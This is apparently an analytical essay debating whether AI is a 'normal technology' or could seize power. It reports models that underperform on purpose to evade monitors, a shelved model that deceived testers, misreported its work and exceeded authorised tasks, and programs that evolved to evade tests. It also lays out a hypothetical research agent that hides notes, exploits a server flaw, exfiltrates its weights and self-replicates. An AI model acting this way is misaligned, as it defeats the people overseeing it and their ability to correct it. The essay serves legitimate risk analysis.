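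That comparison is possible if the tests are realistic enough. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, placed models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) also reports that all the models performed close to chance at telling the institute's real records of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from records that the institute's test software had produced on ordinary tasks.

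This contradicts Li and colleagues less than it seems to, because most of their test transcripts were chats, many of them short questions and answers that resemble an exam. Together, the two studies suggest that models recognise many of the tests developers use, but that developers can build tests models do not recognise. It is less clear how long this will last. The institute tried only a limited set of scenarios, and found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 was already slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling the sabotage tests from harmless real work.

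Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. Kapoor helped write the report and Narayanan was a senior adviser, although it does not necessarily represent either's views. Deception can still be called an engineering problem, since engineering problems can be very hard, but the finding means that nobody can assume engineers will keep up.

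### What OpenAI's tests found

Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, known as its chain of thought. This gives testers an advantage over employers, but the advantage may be shrinking. In September 2026 OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better able to control what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes get past them on sabotage tasks.

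OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade its monitors. Astra also did better than Sol on alignment, drawing about half as many warnings for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well be less inclined to misbehave, but if it did, people would be less likely to notice by reading its reasoning. They would also have less reason to trust the lower number of warnings, since OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on that reasoning. OpenAI says developers need ways to check alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

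Later that month, OpenAI's testing produced the best recent evidence for the opposing view. The company had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it because it did not meet the company's safety and alignment standards. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

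This is the kind of refusal that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. OpenAI tested a system before letting customers use it, found that it was not staying within its limits, and held it back at some commercial cost. The model was very capable, quite unlike the literal-minded robot, and the company's testers still found the problem.

The case proves less about systems that hide their faults well. A test that catches a model misbehaving shows that the model can misbehave, even if it recognised the test. Li and colleagues point out, however, that a model may sometimes misbehave because it has worked out that a simulation has no consequences. A clean result is weaker evidence, because an honest model and a successful deceiver would both produce one. OpenAI's tests caught a model that overstepped its limits and gave poor accounts of its work, but they cannot show how many better-hidden problems they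 missed.

The episode also weakens the idea of a trial period for a reason unrelated to deception. A bookkeeper who has earned her employer's trust is the same person a year later, but an AI assistant may be running on a new model by then. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than the previous model at finishing its tasks but worse at staying in scope. A customer who gave the older model wide access because of its record, and then accepted the update, would have been relying on a different system's record. Organisations can repeat the trial with each new version, but this takes time, and developers release new versions every few months.

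### What markets and regulators punish

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect companies to control AI out of goodwill. Competition has often pushed safety down, as it did in American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats and mines. Consumers and workers find it hard to judge whether products and workplaces are safe, so companies could save money on safety and leave other people to bear the cost. The competition to cut safety ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost.

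The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses self-driving cars to show that safety can be good for business. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry in safety. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, had worse safety results, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla has also been aggressive, and courts and regulators may yet penalize it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety caused much of the difference in the companies' success.

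Four companies are too few to settle whether poor control gets punished, especially when the outcome for one of them was still open. Cruise is the clearest case, and its punishment came largely from a regulator, which revoked its licence. In most countries a company needs no comparable licence to release a general-purpose AI agent. The case is therefore better evidence that good regulation punishes poor control than that markets do so unaided.

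Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms in their feeds. The market did not align the companies' revenue with the public good, and regulators were slow to act. One reason for the difference is that people can usually tell when a car has caused a crash, while researchers still dispute how the algorithms have affected society. Another is that people have had more than a century to develop expectations about road safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

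AI agents could resemble either, depending on what goes wrong. If the bakery's assistant sends £5,000 to a stranger, the owner will notice and blame the company that sold it. If it chooses slightly worse suppliers each month, she may never connect her shrinking profits with the software. Customers can see within minutes whether an agent gives up too easily, but they have no way of seeing whether its chain of thought has become harder for people to monitor.

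Some competition of this kind may already be under way. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra with a technique called looped Transformers, and that several safety experts were alarmed. They feared that rivals would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, wrote that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and he called for an industry-wide standard. This forecast about rivals is not evidence of what they have done, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of why races to the bottom happen. A shared standard is also the sort of remedy Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

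Companies also face pressure from customers, who want an agent that finishes the job. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing the job, but OpenAI withheld it anyway, which is some evidence that companies will give up commercial gains for the sake of control. However, no law constrained competition between companies here, and a company under more financial strain might have decided otherwise.

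Uber's losses could teach other companies a lesson because society survived the accident. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a company might be big enough to take civilisation down with it, which would make its eventual bankruptcy little consolation. Punishment after the event works for small, frequent accidents, but it cannot be the main protection against a disaster that could happen only once.

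### Handing over authority too readily

All of this assumes that organisations want to be careful. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that they will not be. It claims that powerful AI systems will not need to seize control of important systems, because people will give them that control willingly. MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, but essays in this series represent their authors' views, not the institute's.

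The main example compares two investment firms that trade shares using equally good AI. One has a team that studies each recommendation until it understands the reasons, while the other follows the recommendations blindly. Once the AI reliably outperforms human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and careful firms lose business to careless ones. The same essay adds that the most powerful AI system will probably be the best at the widest range of tasks, so people will already have connected it to much of the economy by the time it becomes dangerous.

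*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies. Companies that kept strict human oversight would be at a disadvantage against those that ceded control to AI, and might go out of business. People could lose power even if no AI system sought it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and taxes, and this need would weaken as AI replaced human labour. A state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

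These arguments address the weakest part of the premise about markets. Narayanan and Kapoor write that poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense. That gives companies a reason to control AI while it makes many mistakes. The reason weakens as mistakes become rarer, because a firm that checks everything then pays for checks that almost never find anything. Lack of oversight hurts a firm in the market only as long as it leads to errors that somebody notices.

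Still, investment firms are an odd example for the claim that nobody will restrain a careless firm. Speed has long been profitable in share trading, yet regulators imposed circuit breakers that even the faster firms had to accept. They did so only after the Flash Crash. Narayanan and Kapoor also have better evidence about how fast organisations hand things over to AI. The MIRI essay asserts that people rush to plug new models into every tool they have, which describes some software companies fairly well but not most hospitals.

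The harder part of the objection is that authority given to AI may be difficult to take back. The MIRI essay gives the example of a hospital that saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. Working without AI was normal before the hospital adopted it, but removing it afterwards would mean letting 100 more patients die each week, so nobody would dare to propose that without overwhelming proof of danger. The essay also describes how the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in tribute to Thomas Edison when he died in 1931. Critics objected to the cost and the danger to life, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead.

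Narayanan and Kapoor's controls work best if people plan early for switching AI systems off. A hospital that keeps its old procedures in working order, or buys from two suppliers, can switch off a suspect system for a week. Whether hospitals will pay for these precautions is up to people, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept when they present their thesis as partly a recommendation. The MIRI essay gives reason to doubt that people will follow the recommendation, but no evidence that they cannot.

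### What "access" has to mean

The two sides of this exchange disagree about how careful people will be, but both discuss authority that people give to AI. Four of the five premises are also about authority that people give. The staged trial is a procedure for granting access, and systems that misread commands fail it because someone is deciding whether to give them more access. Tests for deception help a developer make the same decision when considering a release. Markets and regulators punish companies for granting access badly.

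The first premise is the exception, and it holds only if "access" is understood broadly. An AI system needs some access to consequential decisions or machinery to cause a catastrophe, however it gets that access. The next premise is about access that organisations grant, so the argument also needs the premise that an AI system can get dangerous access only if somebody grants it.

Most software plainly has only the access people give it. A bookkeeping program from the 1990s could not open an account that nobody had connected it to. Several of the controls assume that AI is limited in the same way. Least privilege, which restricts a system to the access it needs, protects the payroll only if the assistant cannot bypass the restriction, and a circuit breaker works only if the system it is meant to stop cannot switch it off. Narayanan and Kapoor also propose defences that do not depend on anyone's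 decision to trust a system, such as better cybersecurity and stronger protection for critical infrastructure. People who hold the superintelligence view fear a system that could take access for itself. Such a system would not need to pass a trial or get a manager's approval, so these would be the only defences against it.

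## The objection that AI could take power without being given it

People who hold the superintelligence view object that a capable enough AI system could break into computers that nobody had connected it to, copy itself onto them, and keep gaining power while its developers tried to stop it. AI spreads slowly because people have to choose to adopt it, but such a system would not need anyone's consent, so slow adoption would not protect anyone from it.

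This objection concerns only Narayanan and Kapoor's safety claim, so someone can raise it and still accept everything they write about electric factories. It is also narrower than the fear that people will hand over too much control to AI, because it supposes that AI takes power without anyone deciding to give it up.

### Four premises and four degrees

Writers put the argument in different ways, but it needs four premises:

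1. An AI system becomes capable enough to get into computers, accounts or machines that nobody gave it.
2. It has a motive, which here means only that its training or instructions lead it to act in ways that gain power.
3. It can hold on to what it has gained and use it to gain more.
4. The people defending those systems fail to stop it in time.

An invented example shows how much the last two premises add. An AI company is testing a research agent, a system that plans and runs experiments by itself. The agent's task is to make a small language model run faster. The agent is confined to a group of computers with no internet connection, but it can download software from one company server and upload programs it has written.

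If the agent downloads a piece of software and uses it to speed up the model, that is *permitted use*.

Now suppose the company wipes the agent's files every night. The agent hides its notes inside a program and uploads the program so that it can fetch the notes in the morning. The company allowed uploads, but not for this purpose, so the agent has moved to *out-of-scope use*.

*Unauthorised access* is entry to systems or resources that nobody gave the agent. For example, the agent would gain unauthorised access if it found a flaw in the server, used it to log in as an administrator, and reached the internet from there.

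To have *lasting power*, the agent must keep its control and be able to extend it while people try to remove it. Suppose it copies its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, to rented computers in several countries. It pays the rent with money it earns online. Whenever somebody deletes one copy, the others start two more, so the company can't undo what has happened even though it knows about it.

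The objection depends on the AI gaining lasting power. If the company can stop the agent by shutting down the server and changing the passwords, the event is a security incident rather than a seizure of power. Such an incident could still be terrible, since an hour's control of a chemical plant might kill many people. But human attackers could cause the same kind of disaster, and it does not require an AI system that people cannot remove.

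Turning unauthorised access into lasting power also takes more than better hacking, because the agent has to move a very large file unnoticed, find computers powerful enough to run it, pay for them, and hide who is paying. AI agents got into outside organisations' computers during tests in 2026, so much of the dispute is now about these further steps.

### Why breaking in may be the easier part

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of innovation suggests that AI could become good at breaking into computers early, because the task is closer to chess than to driving. A developer can set up thousands of practice networks, a failed attempt harms nobody, and it is easy to check whether an attempt worked. But defenders can practise in the same way. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to favour defenders, because they can search their own software for flaws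 before an attacker does. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software.

Unreliability also offers less protection here than it does in business. The bakery would never buy an assistant that failed 99 times out of 100. But if a break-in has a 1% chance of working and an agent tries 100 times, the chance that at least one attempt works is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

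This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody responds to the failures, which a competent security team would do.

Lasting power is harder for an unreliable system to gain than unauthorised access because it takes a long series of steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of completing 50 in a row, and any mistake might expose it. Running many copies would improve the chances, since some could survive when others failed. The capability-reliability gap is therefore a better argument against AI gaining lasting power than against it gaining unauthorised access.

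### What would lead a system to seek power

The premise about motive does not require an AI system to be ambitious. In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) suggests that systems that plan well and understand their situation will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. The research agent could speed up its model sooner with more computers, and it couldn't speed it up if somebody switched it off. Carlsmith contrasts this danger with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it, as a power-seeking AI system might.

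Behaviour that evades a test can also arise without anything like a human motive. Carlsmith quotes an account of an experiment with computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. The researcher, Ofria, tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment, so he kept them, and they went on multiplying outside it. When he randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise, the programs evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some still passed.

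Ofria's programs show that selection can produce this behaviour, but nothing outside their own environment could benefit them. An agent also needs more reason to seek lasting power than to seek unauthorised access. If it breaks into a server to finish a task by Friday, it has no use for the server after that. It has a reason to keep its access only if its task has no end, if it expects people to stop it before it finishes, or if training has left it with a general tendency to gather resources. Many tasks end, but some valuable ones, such as managing a company's investments, do not.

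### Given a little, taking the rest

Carlsmith divides his argument into six claims about what will happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that plan, that understand what power would bring them, and that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
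3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in this way and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

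The probability of each claim is conditional on the earlier ones being true, so the overall probability is the product of all six. Someone who gave every claim a 60% chance would get just under 5%. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5% in April 2021, and he had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022.

Little of this argument is about AI taking power without being given it, because most of the claims are about systems that somebody has chosen to deploy. Carlsmith does describe "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence in the world. He thinks problems during testing are generally less dangerous, because developers have more control then, but that they could still do a lot of harm if nobody corrected them.

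He also agrees with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor write about markets. If developers can't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, he expects the robots to sell badly rather than to kill large numbers of cats. He notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders. But he worries about systems that behave well whenever good behaviour is useful to them. A company might deploy such a system because it missed the problem, or because it wanted short-term profit and expected to contain any trouble.

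In that case, people grant some authority and the system takes the rest. Suppose a firm hires the research agent to look after 20 computers, and the agent uses their passwords to get into 2,000 others. Slow adoption helps against this because fewer firms would hire the agent each year, but how much it helps depends on the least careful firm. Carlsmith expects a growing number of organisations, with different incentives and beliefs about the danger, to become able to build such systems.

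He also doubts that people could learn from mistakes here as they did with planes and rockets. He compares the problem to storing an engineered virus that could kill almost everyone. The building that holds such a virus should be able to survive a nuclear attack, even though a bridge does not have to. His doubt matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's historical cases, such as steamboats, mines and early aviation, because those industries became safe only after many accidents.

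### Outthinking people or outnumbering them

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known source of the idea that an AI system could overpower humanity. Holden Karnofsky summarises it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes. Bostrom imagines a system with "cognitive superpowers" that improves its own design, hacks into software around the world, manipulates people, makes a fortune and invents weapons. It also plans well enough not to attempt a takeover that people could detect and stop. Apart from the motive, the four premises almost follow from this description, so the argument depends on whether such a system is possible.

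Karnofsky thinks that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He supposes that AI systems with roughly human abilities all try to overthrow humanity, and sets aside why they would. He writes that people should worry if a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and that a large population of AI systems would be much the same.

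His estimate of that population starts from how much computing it takes to create an AI system and how much it takes to run one. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 FLOP, and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing that went into training could therefore run one copy for

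10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 317 million years, enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. If training took three months, the same computers could run about 1.3 billion copies at once for the next three months. Karnofsky puts 300 million at more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one.

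The inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors", but Karnofsky does not use her central estimates in Cold Takes. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in her central estimate. With her figure, the compute used for the same training run could run only about 32 million copies. His training run is also about ten times as large as her central estimate of what will be available in 2036. He says that using all her central assumptions would give even more copies, though at a later date.

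The result is much smaller for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for a very large recent run. The same amount of compute would run the model for 5 × 10^12 seconds, equivalent to about 160,000 copies running for a year. Since the copies don't sleep, they would work as many hours as about 700,000 full-time employees, which is comparable to a large company's workforce and too few to rival humanity. The calculation also assumes that such a model can do what a skilled person can, which the size of the training run does not establish, and that running it takes 10^14 FLOP per second, which may be too high or too low.

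Both totals describe what a developer could run on its own computers, which an escaped agent would not have. With 1,000 processors, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second, the agent could run 10,000 copies at Karnofsky's rate. To run 300 million copies, it would need about 30 million such processors. Those belong to other people, who would notice if the processors stopped doing their work.

Karnofsky's main scenario avoids this problem because people run the copies themselves. Companies create huge numbers of AI systems because the systems are profitable, and let them take part in decisions and control robots and perhaps weapons. The systems mostly behave well until they can act together. They then need at least one "AI headquarters", a place where nobody can shut off their servers. They might get one by recruiting or blackmailing people who own property, or by taking over a company's servers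 while appearing to work normally. But people grant the systems most of their power in this scenario, and slow adoption would limit that power.

A shorter scenario at the end of Cold Takes comes closest to an AI taking power without being given any. People are cautious and run few AI systems, which leaves the world's computers as what Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One system hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, finds a few human allies, makes money and rents more servers. To an outsider it might look like a group of people who trade shares by computer. Karnofsky thinks this situation is in many ways more dangerous than one with many AI systems, because a single AI would have little competition for server space. On this argument, slow adoption would make it easier for an AI to seize power.

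Whether this could work depends on how fast the system grows. Going from 10 copies to 300 million takes about 25 doublings. If the number doubled every month, this would take about two years, and defenders would have many chances to notice the unexplained demand for computers. If it doubled every day, it would take less than a month. Each copy also has to earn more than its computers cost. Competition from other AI systems would push down the price it could charge for its work, which suggests that wide adoption of AI makes escape less profitable, although it also gives an escaped system more machines to take over.

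The human allies also make it harder to tell whether power was given or taken. A person who rents a server for an AI system has made a decision, even if their government and the system's developer would have forbidden it. A well-paid ally might need little persuading and might not know that the customer was an AI. This is still seizure for the purposes of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the ally has no right to grant the power and nobody checked how the system had performed in earlier, safer work.

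### The agent that escapes in the essay

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions an agent that "escapes" and copies itself in one sentence, the last in a list of reasons their optimism about accidents might be wrong. They defer the scenario to their discussion of misalignment, which does not mention escape or copying.

Some of the measures they discuss there would still help. Tests for deception might catch the agent before it escaped. Financial controls might stop it when it tried to open a bank account, and better cybersecurity would make it harder to get into other people's computers. The staged trial would not help, and their point that human control will remain central to AI deployment would not apply, because nobody has deployed the agent.

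"AI as Normal Technology" notes that defenders can examine the inside of an AI system, but its reply to the objection could be stronger. A developer whose model had escaped would normally still have the original. It could study how the model behaves, and even run it on a copy of the developer's own network to see where it went first. This advantage would shrink if the escaped copies changed themselves, or if the developer did not realise it had lost control.

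"AI as Normal Technology" recommends spreading powerful AI widely, including through open releases that anyone can download and run, because concentration would leave society dependent on a few companies and models. It acknowledges that such measures might make a potential superintelligent AI harder to control. Wide release would give defenders better tools, but it would also increase the number of inconspicuous organisations from which an agent might escape.

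### Burglars and intelligence services

Scott Alexander and his co-authors devote much of the AI Futures Project's reply to disputing the claim that AI adoption is slow. They argue that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that the ones who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. In one survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, and the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. If Alexander and his co-authors are right, people will give AI power sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but this argument doesn't address whether AI could take power without being given it.

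Their argument about control is closer to the objection that AI could seize power. They think a mediocre control system could gain time while AI remains close to human level, but they object to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with phishing, the use of deceptive e-mails to steal passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that mail filters, browser warnings and staff training have become effective against human attackers, and want to strengthen the same defences against AI.

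The AI Futures Project answers with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who says that your enemy is either Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in which case nothing will protect you, or not Mossad, in which case a good password will probably do. Alexander and his co-authors argue that ordinary computer security works because it can assume that you know for certain who some of your friends are, that your enemies won't spend a state's resources on you in particular, and that no hacker can overturn the legal order that protects you. A hostile superintelligence would break all three assumptions. Intelligence agencies cannot rely on them either, which is why they put so much effort into ensuring their own staff are loyal. Alexander and his co-authors conclude that it is better to avoid having an enemy like Mossad, which for AI means solving alignment.

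The comparison shows why a mail filter is little reassurance, but not that AI systems will become that formidable. That claim depends on the authors' forecast that AI will improve itself rapidly, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject. An agent that has just escaped would also lack Mossad's budget, trained staff and state protection, and would have to acquire them before anyone caught it. Intelligence agencies also don't rely on loyalty alone, but limit what each officer can see, which is the least-privilege principle that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

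Alexander and his co-authors make a stronger point about AI as a defender. Narayanan and Kapoor expect better AI to improve defence as well as attack. AI defence works against a human attacker, but if the defender's AI is also misaligned, it might not defend anybody. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, China and the US each use a misaligned AI against the other, and the two systems make a deal. Alexander and his co-authors concede in a footnote that defence might be possible if some AI systems were misaligned and others were not. Their argument therefore depends on how similar the systems' faults are, and a defender could reduce the danger by using simple tools or models from several developers.

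### A median forecast and a less likely disaster

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of the median outcome does not answer an objection about a less likely one. The same difference matters to a bakery owner buying fire insurance. If the chance of a fire is 1 in 300 each year and a fire would cost her £300,000, she loses nothing in the median year but £1,000 a year on average. Evidence that AI is spreading slowly would therefore do little to answer Carlsmith, who put the chance of the catastrophe he describes at about one in ten.

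Her insurer has records of fires, though, and nobody has records of AI takeovers. Carlsmith calls his estimate "highly-unstable" and subjective, and he at least doubled it in 13 months. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such numbers should not decide policy. They add that the effects of the proposed remedies are uncertain too, since limiting who may build powerful AI could make a catastrophe more likely by making everyone depend on a few systems.

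Alexander and his co-authors answer that this standard would rule out risks that governments rightly prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a better-founded risk than catastrophic misalignment, but forecasters disagree about that too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. The AI Futures Project also cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who described a split over Covid-19 in March 2020. The "growthers", who turned out to be right, extrapolated the spread of the virus in Wuhan, while the "base-raters" thought that very bad outcomes were unlikely, even if they couldn't say why.

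Covid is one case, though the critics also mention the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as a fear that came to nothing. They are still right on the narrower point that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite do that. They support research on the risk, early-warning systems, reporting of failures and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help guard against AI seizing power. But they resist restrictions that would be harmful if AI turned out to be normal. The less likely outcome matters most in deciding on those restrictions, and neither side has an estimate of its probability that the other accepts.

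### What both camps agreed

The joint statement of November 2025 in Asterisk shows that the two camps are closer on control than their essays suggest. They agreed that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that tests don't detect. Narayanan and Kapoor signed this seven months after calling deception a mere engineering problem. The concession doesn't refute their view, because they propose controls that work on misaligned systems, but it makes their view depend more on those controls.

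All of them also said that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* group, who fear AI more, add that people might reasonably hand over important responsibilities later, once somebody had rigorously shown the systems to be aligned or adequately controlled.

Both camps think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn to use it against threats such as cyberattacks. This fits poorly with the idea that slow adoption protects against AI seizing power. Both also agree that rapid gains in capability would be dangerous if they happened in secret. If a company kept a powerful new system to itself, banks and power companies would have no reason to prepare for it, and its escape would take them by surprise.

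None of the 11 points deals with an AI system that takes power nobody gave it. The closest one is about how much power people should give to systems that may be misaligned. The signatories still disagree about whether controls would hold against a system that tried to get more power.

The statement also shows that the two sides disagree about where a dangerous system would first appear. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI (AI that at least matches the best humans) depends on a system's surroundings as well as its design, so they don't expect a laboratory to produce it. In their view, a system would have to learn from work in the real world, and people would have time to watch it improve. *AI 2027* predicts that AI companies will automate their own research and reach strong AGI soon afterwards. In Asterisk, three of its authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI.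 If they are right, the most capable system in the world may still be in a closed test environment when it first becomes able to leave without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is strongest for abilities that require practice among people, such as running a business or winning allies, and weakest for breaking into computers, which a system can practise inside the laboratory.

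## Whether greater capability brings power by itself

An AI agent that has broken into a computer still has to turn that access into money, allies and more computers. People who fear that AI could seize power assume that a capable enough system could do this. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it, and this doubt is their first response to the objection, ahead of all the controls. They argue that capability does not bring power by itself, and that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. In April 2025 they also made two predictions, about forecasting and persuasion, which researchers have since begun to test.

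### Tools, knowledge and limits outside the machine

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor trace human power to knowledge and tools rather than biology, and call modern humans "superintelligent" compared with their early ancestors. On this view, people will add AI to their tools as they have added earlier technologies, so any gain in AI is also a gain for the people who use it. A better artificial brain could leave people behind for good if their power came from their brains instead. A bakery owner could not spot an invoice that a fraudster's AI had forged perfectly, but her own AI might.

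Narayanan and Kapoor add that some of the most valuable knowledge comes only from experiments on people. Nobody can learn whether a drug works or what a tax will do by reasoning alone, and societies limit how fast anyone may run such experiments. They write in their guide that these limits "are (and should be) external" to AI systems, so they think self-improvement cannot remove them.

Greater capability helps an AI system overcome some external limits more than others. A clinical trial takes as long as the patients take to recover, however clever the scientist. A password, a spending limit or a bank's identity check is also outside the system, but how well it holds depends on who is trying to get past it. So self-improvement might well help a system get past a password, though it would not shorten the trial.

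### Stalin and the steam engineer

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, also disputes the link between capability and power. When someone asked him what intelligence was, he said it was the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined power by mistake, and that on his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the people with the most of it, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

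Patel argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept his government as legitimate. Games like Go and Diplomacy give the wrong idea about power because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning alone, and Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same about chess. AI companies are making their models better at economically valuable tasks such as coding, which Patel thinks has little to do with gaining power. He does not deny that an AI system could seek power, or that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives.

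Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

The comparison between physicists and presidents is weaker than it looks, because people differ from one another much less than a superintelligence would differ from them. Height may be a poor predictor of which professional basketball player scores the most points, but only because they are all tall. Patel's point about groups can also support the opposite conclusion. A reader who replied to him on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that an AI system can run as thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals. Humans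 have to bring together a planner, a physicist and a politician who may not get on, whereas one AI might have the abilities of all three. Its copies would be more like a whole country of people with Trevithick's abilities than like Trevithick alone.

The reader also claims, without evidence, that no human could prevent such copies from reaching their goals. Copies can agree among themselves without having any authority over anybody else. A thousand brilliant engineers with no money, legal standing or customers would have to earn, borrow or steal everything they need. Patel's argument is therefore a good argument against a quick route to lasting power, because lasting power requires other people to cooperate or at least not object. It does little against unauthorised access, because someone who logs in with a minister's password does not need anybody's trust.

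Patel's argument only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. If automated firms win by ordinary competition, customers and shareholders will have given them their power, which is close to the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep directing such firms, but Patel gives no reason to think they will.

### Keeping up by using AI

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to their claim that people with AI can match AI. In chess, a person paired with a program can hardly do better than accept every move it suggests. They think few real tasks are like this, because people's main weakness is speed and most work does not require rapid calculation or fast reactions. When a task does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

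But speed is useful for more than reactions. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He used to think that AI lacked the judgement people acquire from living in the world. He now thinks this matters less, because people often rely on judgement when they have no time for analysis. If he is right, enough speed can make up for much of the judgement that AI lacks.

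The effect grows with the number of copies. A reader replying to Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023), an essay on the limits of prediction, imagines an AI that imitates 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each working at 100 times human speed. It would not know everything, but it would plainly be far more capable than humanity is now. Nobody knows how to build such an AI, and even Karnofsky's smaller population of copies would need more computers than an escaped system could easily get.

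Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders may run fast copies too, but waiting for human approval slows those copies down. Suppose an attacker's AI acts on its own all night, while the bakery's AI waits for the owner to approve each response in the morning. She can close the gap by letting her AI act alone, but that moves her towards the extreme they warn against, in which people leave safety decisions to the machine. Tools that act quickly within narrow limits, like Narayanan and Kapoor's reactor controls, partly solve this problem, but they work best against attacks that somebody expected.

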